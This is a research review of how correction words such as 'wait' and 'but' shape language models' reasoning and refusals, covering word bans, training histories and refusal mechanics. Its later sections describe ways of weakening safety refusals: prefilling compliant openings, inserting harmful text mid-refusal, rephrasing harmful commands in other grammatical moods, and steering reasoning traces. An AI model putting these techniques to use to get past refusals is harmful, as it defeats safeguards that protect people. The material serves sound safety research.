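This fits the idea that "Wait" makes the model look back at what it has written. But "Wait" was compared with whatever word the model would otherwise have used, so "Hmm" or even "Then" might cause the same shift. Attention also shows only where a head draws information from, not whether that information changes the answer. Activation patching would better test whether the shift leads to corrections.

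### Banning the words

The opposite intervention stops a reasoning model from writing correction markers. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) did this with a method called NoWait, described in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They listed words including "wait", "hmm", "but", "however", "alternatively", "check" and "again", then gave every token containing a listed word such a low score that the model would almost never pick it.

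| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% (30% shorter) | 73.3% → 71.3% (16%) | 66.7% → 68.0% (31%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% (28%) | 70.0% → 69.3% (26%) | 59.3% → 62.7% (23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% (13%) | 81.3% → 83.3% (16%) | 66.7% → 64.4% (14%) |

Each cell gives accuracy before and after the ban, with the reduction in length in brackets. Each AIME score comes from five runs on 30 problems, so a change of two points is three answers out of 150. Some of the larger gains on the AMC may come from more traces finishing within the token limit, because the researchers counted any trace that reached 32,768 tokens as wrong.

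The ban did more harm to other models. Two models that reason about images lost accuracy on all four image tests. Most of the losses were under 3 points, but on EMMA-mini, where both models scored lowest without the ban, one fell from 34.8% to 27.5% and the other from 32.0% to 28.0%. Three smaller Qwen3 models held up well on the AMC but lost more than 12 points on AIME 2025. Wang, Feng and colleagues attribute this to training, since these models learned from other models' traces, while Qwen3-32B learned through reinforcement learning. This is plausible, but the three models are also smaller, at 4 to 14 billion parameters, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of size.

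A model can still check its work when words like "wait" are banned. In one example, Qwen3-32B still noticed and discarded a false solution and checked its answer against both original equations. Without the ban, it went through essentially the same algebra five times. NoWait therefore tests whether models need these particular words, and only indirectly whether they need to check their work.

### Why adding can help when banning does little harm

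The results are easier to reconcile if the first check helps much more than the fifth. Suppose each check has an independent 50% chance of catching an error. Adding a first check raises the chance of catching it from 0% to 50%, while removing the fifth lowers it only from 97% to 94%. Real checks are not independent, since a model that misses an error once may well miss it again in the same way, so later checks probably help even less.

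Qwen3-32B appears in both sets of experiments, and its results fit this account well. With its reasoning mode off, it recovered from 4.5% of Tsui's planted errors, and adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%. The model would rarely have reconsidered its answer without the word. With its reasoning mode on, banning "wait" and similar words changed its scores on competition problems by about two points in either direction. In that mode it already checked its work repeatedly and could still do so in other words. The account also fits the finding that removing the hesitation circuit shortened another model's reasoning and lowered its accuracy mainly on the hardest problems.

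However, the two experiments used different problems, and only Tsui's guaranteed an error to correct. A direct test would plant the same errors in Qwen3-32B's reasoning with thinking mode on, then ban words like "wait". If recovery stayed close to 89.4%, the words would matter little once a model had learned to check its work. If recovery fell sharply, the losses under NoWait would be small mainly because the model had few errors it could fix.

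## How training gives a model its use of these words

Adding "Wait" after an error can help only if the model already associates the word with a change of course. A model learns that association in training, which usually has several stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of mostly web text. Mid-training continues this on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection, and developers call the result a base model. They may then fine-tune the base model on example responses, such as reasoning traces from a stronger model. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many solutions to a problem and training raises the probability of the tokens in solutions that reach the right answer.

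### Whether reinforcement learning invents "wait"

In the best-known account, models' use of these words comes from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, starting directly from a base model, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that ten words, including "wait", "but" and "however", became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000. DeepSeek didn't adjust the count of the ten words for response length, so longer responses alone would have raised it.

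A model may already use a word before reinforcement learning makes it more frequent. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from, and found that it already wrote "Aha" and "wait". Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model writes, so a model that never writes "wait" can't learn from the results of writing it.

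*Inherited, Not Invented* tests this by tracing the word "wait" through 120 finished models and their known training histories. In 18 cases, developers or the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that rarely wrote "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet 17 of the 18 models still wrote "wait" fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. Some of the gain probably came from learning the expected answer format, since at least one base model scored poorly because of its prompt template.

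The exception was a version of Qwen3-4B, whose base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, it wrote the word 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, or about 126 times in a sample of that size. The researchers suspect that Qwen3's pretraining data already contained some reasoning traces, but Alibaba's description of the data doesn't confirm or rule this out. Even a word that rare appears often enough to be reinforced, because training generates many millions of tokens.

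A model can check its work without writing "wait". In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), responses containing "rethink", "recheck" or "recalculate" became more common as training on a single problem went on. One model in *Inherited, Not Invented* was trained with this method and never wrote "wait". In that paper's own runs on Qwen2.5-Math, "however" made up at least 99.6% of sentence-opening correction markers by the end of training. These models may therefore have kept a way of introducing an objection, although the percentage doesn't show how often they used it.

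### The same base model with and without reasoning traces

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces had a very different effect from reinforcement learning. Of 14 models whose base model did not use "wait", 13 wrote it at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens after fine-tuning. This cutoff is ten times the one for the reinforcement learning runs, but applying either cutoff to both groups would change each count by at most one.

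Four models built on Qwen2.5-32B make the contrast especially clear:

| Model | Training after the base model | MATH-500 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning only | 91.4% | under 0.01 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo 32B | Reinforcement learning only | 83.8% | 0 |
| R1-32B | Reasoning traces | 89.5% | 3.25 |
| QwQ-32B | Undisclosed starting data, then reinforcement learning | 89.6% | 4.42 |

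Open-Reasoner-Zero wrote "wait" four times in almost 2.4 million tokens and still had the highest accuracy of the four models. The word is evidently not needed to solve these problems.

OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B was the only fine-tuned model that didn't adopt "wait". It opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. *Inherited, Not Invented* gives rates of 98.3 per thousand for "but", 28.1 for "perhaps" and 0.2 for "wait". The first figure is probably per thousand sentences, since otherwise nearly one token in ten would be a "but" at the start of a sentence. Nvidia trained this model on responses from DeepSeek-R1-0528. When Tsui planted errors in R1-0528's replies, its most common first word afterwards was "But" on both the GSM8K problems and the harder ones. Nemotron may have acquired its frequent use of "but" from R1-0528's responses.

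### "Wait" through the training of OLMo-3

OLMo-3 is useful here because its developers released versions of the model from every stage of training, along with the data. These are the rates for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Stage | MATH-500 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| After mid-training | 35.7% | 4.03 |
| Finished base model | 51.2% | 4.94 |
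| After reinforcement learning from the base model | 84.9% | 12.68 |

The hundredfold rise came in mid-training. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers included reasoning traces at that stage to prepare the model for later training. These traces, some of which came from QwQ and Gemini models, made up about 8.3% of the 100 billion tokens. The timing is consistent with the traces causing the rise, but mathematics, code and question-answer data also made up a much larger share of this mixture than of the pretraining data. Only a second run without the traces could show whether they were responsible.

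Reinforcement learning then more than doubled the rate, plausibly because it rewards a whole solution at once. If one "wait" leads to a useful check, every other "wait" in that solution also becomes more likely, including those that did nothing. On one problem, the base model wrote the word 10 times and the final version 36 times, in solutions of similar length. The base model wrote "Wait, is that correct?", while the final version also used the word before trivial statements such as "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

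Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. When the researchers applied their own recipe to the same base model, the rate of "wait" fell to 0.81 times its starting value after 400 steps, whereas in the released run it had risen to 1.58 times by that step. On a second branch of OLMo-3, which went through fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, the rate only rose from 3.86 to 4.52.

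The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that opened with "Wait,", which brought the word's rate to 7.52 per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word did not appear at all in a sample of three million tokens, although the researchers had expected it to become more common. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6% over the same steps. The word also disappeared when they gave the model more room to finish its solutions.

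When they taught the model to write the neutral "Next," instead, the same later training removed 88% of it. That training therefore seems to remove most habits taught by a small set of examples, though it removed "Wait," more thoroughly. Perhaps the 512 solutions taught the model to write the word but not to do anything useful after it. In OLMo-3, the word came with billions of tokens of worked reasoning.

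### Testing whether "wait" signals an error

A model that writes "wait" more often might be noticing more errors or just using the word more freely. *Inherited, Not Invented* tests which by injecting errors. The researchers took the opening steps of a correct solution and made a copy with one arithmetic error. They let the model continue from each version and recorded whether a correction marker appeared within two sentences. The model had to produce the marker itself, unlike in the tests that add "Wait".

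Let H be the share of continuations with a marker after an error (hits) and F the share with a marker after correct steps (false alarms). The test then uses two measures from signal detection theory:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Higher sensitivity means the marker separates errors from correct steps better. A lower criterion means the model is more likely to write the marker, whether the step is wrong or correct.

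Suppose one model writes "wait" after 50% of errors and 16% of correct steps, while another writes it after 84% of errors and 50% of correct steps. Both have a sensitivity (d′) of 1, so the word distinguishes errors from correct steps equally well in both. But the criterion is 0.5 for the first model and −0.5 for the second, which writes "wait" much more readily.

Here are the results for "wait" in OLMo-3, before and after reinforcement learning from the base model:

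| Model | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

For the base model, z(47.1%) is −0.073 and z(19.9%) is −0.845, so the sensitivity is −0.073 + 0.845 = 0.77 and the criterion is ½(0.073 + 0.845) = 0.46. When all correction markers were counted together, sensitivity also rose, from 0.57 to 1.09, and the criterion also fell, from 0.11 to −0.24.

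The connection between "wait" and errors grew stronger as the word became more common, although the researchers had predicted that the word would lose this connection. They describe the marker as a more sensitive but more liberal alarm, which is accurate but could mislead, because the criterion falls whenever hits rise, even if false alarms stay the same. About four-fifths of the criterion's fall for "wait" came from extra hits, and the rest came from extra false alarms.

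Even so, most uses of "wait" may follow correct steps, because correct steps are more common. If one step in ten contained an error, 21% of the base model's uses of "wait" would follow an error, compared with 24% after reinforcement learning. The true figures could differ, since the test used only planted arithmetic errors, which may be easier to notice than a model's own mistakes.

Wang and colleagues, who banned correction markers with NoWait, argue that reinforcement learning doesn't teach models when a check is necessary, and so leaves their threshold for checking too low. The OLMo-3 run from the base model partly supports this, since false alarms rose, but the model also became better at telling errors from correct steps. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 that had already learned from reasoning traces, reinforcement learning slightly raised the threshold, with the criterion going from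 −0.20 to −0.05.

### Correction markers in training data

Tsui looked for the source of the self-correction blind spot in fine-tuning data and counted uses of "Wait", "But", "However", "No", "Hold on", "Alternatively" and "Hmm".

| Dataset | Median markers per example | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary instruction datasets | 0 | 1 |
| s1K-1.1 | 0 | 5 |
| Mixture-of-Thoughts | 30 | 202 |
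| OpenThoughts3 | 170 | 278 |

Ordinary instruction data consists mostly of polished answers, so it contains few examples of a mistake followed by a correction. The last two datasets contain reasoning traces. Part of the gap must come from length, because a long trace has more room for every word, but length can't explain a median of zero.

Tsui's figure of zero for s1K-1.1 is odd, because s1.1-32B was trained on that dataset and writes "wait" very often. Tsui may have counted only the final solutions and not the traces, in which case the figure is weak evidence of what the model learned.

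To test whether the data causes the blind spot, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from Mixture-of-Thoughts, each at most 1,024 tokens long. More than 98% came from outside mathematics. The blind spot shrank by 76.0% on average across the three sets of problems:

| Problems | Accuracy, error in the model's reply | Accuracy, error in the user's message | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 13.6% → 61.9% | 79.7% → 67.8% | 82.9% → 8.8% |
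| GSM8K problems | 1.9% → 36.3% | 65.2% → 55.6% | 97.1% → 34.7% |
| Harder problems | 2.0% → 23.2% | 18.1% → 29.5% | 88.9% → 21.2% |

On the first two sets, the blind spot shrank partly because the model got worse at correcting the user's errors. If its accuracy in correcting them had stayed at 65.2% on the GSM8K problems, the blind spot would have fallen only to 44.3%. The model still became far better at correcting its own errors. It probably didn't learn enough mathematics to explain this from so few examples, almost none of them mathematical. It more likely learned a general habit of going back over what it had written.

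This is better causal evidence than the comparison of finished models, because Tsui changed the training of a single model. But reasoning traces contain much more than correction markers. A stricter test would be to fine-tune a model on the same traces with the markers deleted and the corrections left in. This would separate the effect of learning the words from the effect of learning to correct.

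### Different training, different uses

If models inherit these words from their data, models with different data should use them differently. Tsui's list of the most common first word after a planted error supports this:

| Model | Trivial questions | GSM8K problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Wait (37.7%) | Wait (72.5%) | Wait (76.8%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Wait (86.1%) | Wait (67.7%) | However (21.7%) |
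| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | No (32.4%) | But (26.7%) | But (48.6%) |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning mode | After (100%) | The (28.8%) | I (18.9%) |

Qwen3-32B recovered from 89.4% of the planted errors in this mode, even though its most common first words were not correction markers. Counting only "wait" would therefore miss much of the correction in Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1-0528.

The effect of banning words also varies between models. In the tests by Hwang and colleagues, banning the words linked to wrong answers lowered accuracy in R1-32B and QwQ-32B but raised it from 70.2% to 71.2% in s1.1-32B. Banning the words linked to correct answers instead, such as "therefore" and "so", raised s1.1-32B's accuracy more, to 74.9%, and slightly lowered the other two models' scores.

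All three models have the same base and the same size, so training is the most likely reason for the difference. But the banned words varied, and QwQ-32B's list included "the". Banning that word could have done damage unrelated to reasoning. Size seems to have less effect on which words go with right and wrong answers, since the lists for the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter R1 models were nearly the same.

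An effect of "wait" in one model family is therefore weak evidence that the word has the same effect in another, and further training can change the effect within a family. Developers of monitoring tools that treat the word as a sign of doubt would need to measure hits and false alarms again after each round of training. They would also need separate measurements for tasks other than mathematics, because nearly all of these results come from mathematics.

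## Connectives inside refusals

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from problems with checkable answers, where a model may write hundreds of connectives before it answers. Most refusals become clear within a few words, so connectives have far fewer chances to change the outcome.

### How refusals open and where they decline

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and classified the 3,200 responses. The models replied without complying 77% of the time. About 90% of these replies stated the refusal outright, and only 3% gave an explanation specific to the request before the refusal. The 3% figure is approximate because the language model that labelled the replies was less reliable on this feature than on most others.

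Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, looked more closely at where a refusal begins. They collected 8,512 refusals that seven open models wrote under greedy decoding. A detector recognised most of them from standard openings such as "I cannot". Two Claude models then labelled the refusals it missed, going by the first clause of each reply:

| First clause of the refusal | Number |
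|---|---|
| Sympathises, gives a disclaimer or asks for context | 263 |
| Objects to the request or its premise | 188 |
| Declines outright, in words the detector didn't cover | 181 |
| Offers help or starts to comply, with an explicit refusal later | 31 |
| Offers help or starts to comply, with no explicit refusal later | 29 |
| Opened differently when the model ran again | 23 |

The 31 replies that opened helpfully and then declined make up 0.36% of all the refusals. Two small Gemma 4 models wrote 24 of them, Llama-3.1-8B wrote six and Qwen2.5-7B wrote one. In 29 of the 31, the refusal came before any of the requested content, usually straight after an offer to help. It began a median of 22 tokens into the reply.

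Howard and colleagues don't say how many of these replies used "but" or "however" to change direction. The figure of 31 also leaves out replies such as "I understand the request, but I cannot", because the labelling rules put them in the sympathetic group. Adding all 263 replies in that group would raise the share to only about 3.5%.

"But" is common in refusals because many start with a stock apology. On one set of harmful requests, 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". The apology has already signalled a refusal, so "but" doesn't change the direction of the reply. A different connective would probably just produce an odd-sounding refusal.

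This formula is also going out of use. Li and colleagues found apologies in more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024, but in only 0–4% by early 2026. Across the 16 models, 55% of refusals offered help with a different request and 39% supplied an alternative. "But" can introduce the help, as in "I can't write that, but I can explain the law", or the refusal, as in "I can help with your essay, but I can't write it", so a simple count of "but" in refusals would mix the two uses.

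### "But" as a refusal token

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, found that "but" is among the words whose probability rises most when LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, faces a harmful request after safety training. Such a model starts with a response made entirely of blanks. At each step it predicts a token for every blank but fixes only some of these predictions, so it may fix a word in the middle of the response before it fixes the first.

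The researchers compared each token's probability in the trained model and in its base version. They scored a token v as

s(v) = average of [probability of v in the trained model − probability of v in the base model].

The researchers averaged over a set of harmful requests, the first eight steps and the first eight positions in the response. They then removed tokens that were also common in responses to harmless coding tasks. "But" came fifth on LLaDA's final list of ten, after "sorry", "cannot", "unable" and the ending of "can't". It wasn't among the ten for Dream, the other diffusion model they tested.

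The ranking probably reflects LLaDA's fixed way of refusing. About 97% of its safe responses to those requests followed the pattern "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." Any word in that sentence will score highly, whether or not it helps cause the refusal. The coding tasks are also a weak filter, because "but" is rare in code and could be just as common in ordinary conversation as in refusals. The researchers tested the effect of fixing a single word early only with "sorry" and "can't", so they have no causal result for "but".

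### Why the first words matter so much

Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that safety training changes a model's output mainly over the first few tokens of a response. A base model without this training will often complete a refusal if researchers write its opening words. A safety-trained model becomes much more likely to help with a harmful request if its reply starts with agreement.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation. They use "autoregressive consistency" for the tendency of a language model to continue in whatever direction its text has already taken. Their argument runs as follows:

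1. Once a refusal is under way, the base model is already nearly certain of each next token. For any small number ε, there is a position after which the model gives the next token in the training example a probability above 1 − ε.
2. Training changes a probability by changing the token scores behind it. When one token has nearly all the probability, small changes in the scores barely matter. If A is the table of these sensitivities, the sum of its squared entries is below 2ε.
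3. Suppose the scores respond to the model's parameters at a rate of at most C. The probabilities at late positions then respond at a rate below C√(2ε), which is close to zero when ε is small.
4. Early tokens therefore supply most of the training signal. An update leaves the late positions almost as they were, so the same argument applies to the next update.

The simplest case is ordinary fine-tuning on example refusals, where the push on the correct token's score is 1 − p, and p is the probability the model already gives that token. If a base model gives "I'm" a probability of 0.05 as the first word of its reply, the push is 0.95. If it gives "help" a probability of 0.99 after "I'm sorry, but I can't", the push is only 0.01. Likewise, a "but" that nearly always follows "I'm sorry" receives little direct training.

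The measurements support only a weaker version of this. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but settled at around 0.5, where the training signal is still half its maximum. A refusal also has many more late tokens than early ones. Lyu and colleagues reply that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, because many phrasings can continue the same refusal. That is a fair defence, but it suggests that later tokens still receive a training signal, which perhaps mostly affects the phrasing. Their theorem also assumes a learning rate low enough to keep the total parameter change small, an assumption that may not hold in real training.

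Inserted text can disrupt a refusal partway through a reply as well as at the start. When Lyu and colleagues forced a short stretch of harmful text into the middle of a refusal, two chat models went on to produce harmful text more than 75% of the time. But the inserted text was itself harmful, so the result is weak evidence for what a connective would do alone.

An ordinary model writes the beginning of its reply first, but a diffusion model can write other parts first. Wang, Shi and colleagues fixed a short refusal at different places in the response before LLaDA's base model had written anything else. Without the refusal, 86% of responses to harmful requests were unsafe. This fell to 8% with the refusal at the start, 35% with it halfway through and 42% with it three-quarters of the way through. Writing the refusal first therefore reduced unsafe responses wherever it was placed, but the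 effect was much larger at the start.

Where a refusal appears in a training example also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals. They kept each refusal's explanation but moved the sentence declining the request.

| Position of the refusal sentence in training | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless questions answered | Mistral-7B: harmless questions answered |
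|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 39% | 49% |
| Middle | 58% | 57% |
| End | 60% | 60% |

These questions come from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Both models still complied with no more than 4% of harmful requests in every version. The difference may arise because a model can easily learn to produce a stock opening whenever a request contains a word like "kill", while an explanation depends more on what the user asked. The researchers moved the whole sentence, including any apology, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of "but".

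Whether a model will refuse is often predictable before it writes a word. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations at the last token of the prompt. Given one request that the model would refuse and one that it would answer, the classifier scored the first higher more than 99% of the time in all seven models. In Qwen2.5-7B, "sorry" became the leading prediction for its position only at layer 22 or 23 of 28.

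The opening words may therefore express a refusal that the prompt has already made likely, but forcing a different opening can still change the result. A connective in the user's request could influence the activations that the classifier reads, while one in the reply comes later and would have to overcome the effects of both the prompt and the opening.

### The nearest evidence on changing a connective

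No known study swaps only the connective in a request or a reply and measures whether the model refuses. In tests of sentiment and paraphrase, *When Do Discourse Markers Affect Computational Sentence Understanding?* (2023) replaced connectives with ones that mark a different relation. Performance fell, most of all when the swap involved "but". Such a swap can evidently change how a model represents a sentence, but the tests didn't cover refusals.

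Experiments on grammatical mood come closer to testing connectives, because changing a request's mood, like changing its connectives, alters its form but not its topic. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms. Each of the 16 models they tested complied more often with at least one of these forms than with the command. Depending on the model, the form that weakened refusal most raised compliance by 15 to 71 percentage points.

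These figures overstate the change in a typical reply, because they count a request as answered if any of ten attempts succeeds. If a change of form raises the chance of compliance from 1% to 10% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts rises from 10% to 65%. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the increase was 60 points on this measure but 24 points with a single greedy reply.

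Klerings and colleagues also found an internal feature in this Gemma model that is associated with commands. When they strengthened it, the model refused every harmful request that it had previously answered in the other forms. Strengthening randomly chosen features made it refuse only 18% of them. Strengthening the command feature also made the model refuse about half to two-thirds of the harmless but alarming requests it had answered, so the feature makes refusal more likely whether or not the request is harmful.

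A classifier for harmful content was about equally accurate on all the grammatical forms, at around 70%, so the models' activations apparently still carried information about harm when the refusals disappeared. The training data may partly explain why they disappeared. In three public post-training datasets, commands outnumbered questions at every stage, making up 59% to 87% of the prompts.

*Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) tested whether a language model's refusals depend on the meaning of the complete message. Each of its 108 matched sets contained a harmful statement, the same claim as a question, and that question followed by an affirmation of the claim. Qwen3.5-VL-27B refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the reaffirmed questions. The reaffirmed question endorses the same claim as the statement, so the refusal rate should have returned to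 about 30% if refusal depended only on the claim and the speaker's commitment to it.

In 13 of these sets, the model refused only the statement. The researchers reran the reaffirmed question, replacing the activations at the last 21 positions of the prompt, in one layer, with those from the statement. The model then refused in 12 of the 13 cases, so those activations still contained a difference that affected refusal. But replacing so many activations comes close to recreating the run on the statement, so the result doesn't show what the difference represents.

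A connective's effect might be hard to find at the word itself if it has spread to later positions. In a related test, Xu and colleagues copied activations from questions into statements in 14 cases where the model refused only the statement. Copying them at the final punctuation mark alone never changed the result, but copying them from the mark to the end of the prompt always did. They tested layers 51 to 55 of 64, by which point the mark's effect had evidently spread to later positions. Bhattacharyya and Wein found something similar for "so" and "yet", where changes at the connective stopped having an effect in the later layers.

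This evidence makes it plausible that a connective in a request can shift refusal. It can't be used to estimate the size of that effect because, unlike replacing "but" with "yet", changing a sentence's mood rearranges several words, and turning a statement into a question withdraws the speaker's commitment to it.

### A connective-swap test for refusals

A direct test needs requests in which several connectives read naturally. One harmless example, from a question about computers, is "It's an old process, but I need to kill it." Replacing "but" with "yet" preserves the contrast, while "so" makes the relation causal. Each harmless request should have a harmful partner with the same structure. An experimenter needs these pairs to tell whether a swap makes the model refuse more of everything or helps it separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

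People would first have to check that every version of a request asks for the same thing and is equally harmful. If a new connective changes the user's apparent purpose, a different reply may be correct. The experimenter would then sample perhaps 100 replies to each of these versions:

- the original request
- the original request again, as a separate batch
- the request with a near-synonym for another word, such as "want" for "need"
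- the request with another connective from the same class
- the request with a connective from a different class

Let p be the share of refusals with the original request and q the share after a change. If the experimenter draws one reply at random from each version, the chance that one refuses and the other doesn't is

flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

As in the fence problem, chance alone causes many of these flips. The resampling baseline is the average disagreement between two replies to the same version, which is 2p(1 − p) for the original request and 2q(1 − q) for the changed one:

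baseline = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q).

Subtracting the baseline from the flip rate leaves (p − q)², which is zero only when the change has no effect on the refusal rate. These invented figures show the calculation for one pair of requests:

| Request and change | Refusal rate | Flip rate | Baseline | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, another word | 10% → 12% | 19.6% | 19.6% | 0.0 points |
| Harmless, same-class connective | 10% → 14% | 21.2% | 21.0% | 0.2 points |
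| Harmless, different-class connective | 10% → 40% | 42.0% | 33.0% | 9.0 points |
| Harmful, another word | 90% → 88% | 19.6% | 19.6% | 0.0 points |
| Harmful, same-class connective | 90% → 86% | 21.2% | 21.0% | 0.2 points |
| Harmful, different-class connective | 90% → 80% | 26.0% | 25.0% | 1.0 point |

For the harmless request with a different-class connective, the flip rate is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42. The baseline is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.33, so the excess is 9 points. In the last row, the flip rate is 26%, but resampling accounts for 25 of those 26 points.

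The experimenter should also report the refusal rates, since squaring shrinks a 10-point difference to 1 point. The excess is useful because opposite changes don't cancel out. If a swap raises refusal from 10% to 40% on one request and lowers it from 40% to 10% on another, the average refusal rate stays the same, but the average excess is 9 points.

With 100 replies per version, the margin of error is about 11 points on the 30-point difference and 10 points on the 10-point difference. A single pair could reveal only large effects, so the test would need many pairs. The second batch of replies to the original request would show how much of the apparent excess comes from sampling error.

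The baseline matters for refusals because sampling alone can change whether a model refuses. Howard and colleagues sampled replies from Qwen2.5-7B to harmful requests that it had refused under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, 4.3% of the samples were coherent replies that didn't refuse, even though the requests were unchanged. An experimenter who compared a greedy reply to the original request with a sampled reply to an edited one would count such cases as effects of the edit.

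A separate version of the test would change the connective in the model's reply. The experimenter would prefill the reply up to the connective and vary only that word, using positions where the model gives a reasonable probability to connectives from more than one class. Such positions may be rare in refusals, because replies seldom open helpfully and then decline. Any reasoning mode should be off for this test, because the reasoning trace may determine the outcome before the reply begins.

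## Connectives in the reasoning that comes before a refusal

A reasoning model may write a trace of hundreds of words about a request before it replies. If the trace contains "The user wants to clear a wasps' nest, but some of these poisons are dangerous", the "but" could mark the point where the model shifts from helping to refusing. No known study changes only the connective at such a point. The closest experiments measure the effect of the whole trace, its opening sentence, or a passage where the model's stance on the request changes.

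### How much the trace affects the outcome

Suppose a model complies with a request in half of its attempts. Replies that follow the same reasoning trace will all comply or all refuse if the trace determines the outcome, but they will be mixed if chance determines it while the model writes the reply.

To find out which happens, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) used 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, plus 500 more borderline ones for this test. Four open models wrote five reasoning traces for each prompt and five replies for each trace. Three of the models, R1-Llama-8B, R1-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, were trained to reason using a larger model's traces. OpenAI trained the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, to reason about safety policies in its trace.

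A copy of GPT-OSS-20B scored the replies without seeing the traces, using the formula

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2.

The refusal rating is 1 if the model declines and 0 if it doesn't, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. The overall score is therefore 0 for a refusal and 1 for a full answer. The researchers compared the standard deviation of all the scores for a prompt with the average standard deviation among replies that share a trace.

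| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation, all replies to a prompt | Standard deviation, trace fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace reduced the variation by 38% to 93%. Part of this reduction comes from comparing groups of 25 replies with groups of five. If a model complied in 4% of attempts regardless of its trace, the average standard deviation would be about 0.15 in groups of 25 and 0.075 in groups of five, because most small groups would contain no compliant reply. At a compliance rate of 50%, group size would account for a drop of only about 12%. The averages for the first three models are therefore hard to interpret, but the drop in GPT-OSS-20B is too large to be explained by group size.

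The evidence from individual prompts is firmer. For one prompt, the researchers took five reasoning traces from R1-Llama-8B and sampled ten replies from each. Every reply complied fully after two of the traces and refused after the other three. This split would almost never happen by chance, so on some prompts the trace does determine whether the model refuses. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) also found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that a model is harder to steer towards compliance through its activations when the trace from a refusal is kept fixed.

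Agreement among replies doesn't show which part of the trace matters. One trace from GPT-OSS-20B ends with "Must refuse", and nearly any reply after that will be a refusal. The words that led to this decision could be anywhere before it.

### Opening sentences with opposite outcomes

Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the part of the reasoning trace that decides the reply. They cut traces after each sentence and had the model finish the trace and reply, ten times per cut. They sampled 32 prompts per model from those where the trace affected the reply most. On these prompts, the standard deviation was at least 0.43 across all replies but averaged no more than 0.03 among replies with the same trace.

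In R1-Llama-8B, the outcome usually stopped varying early, often after the first sentence, while in GPT-OSS-20B the variation fell gradually over the trace. Training could explain the difference, since R1-Llama-8B learned by imitating traces, but the models also differ in size.

The researchers then prefilled R1-Llama-8B's trace with different opening sentences that it had written itself, and generated 15 completions from each. They also tried the same sentences on R1-Qwen-7B. They list 28 openings for six prompts, which fall into three groups according to how they present the request:

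| How the opening presents the request | Openings | Mean score, R1-Llama-8B | Mean score, R1-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else is asking ("someone is asking me how to") | 9 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Neutral or mixed ("I need to help this person") | 5 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| It is the model's own task ("I'm trying to figure out how") | 14 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

Every sentence in the first group led R1-Llama-8B to refuse almost every time. Sentences in the last group mostly led it to help, though many differed from those in the first group by only a few words. A model that starts by describing a user's request has already separated the user's aim from its own, which may make refusing a more natural continuation.

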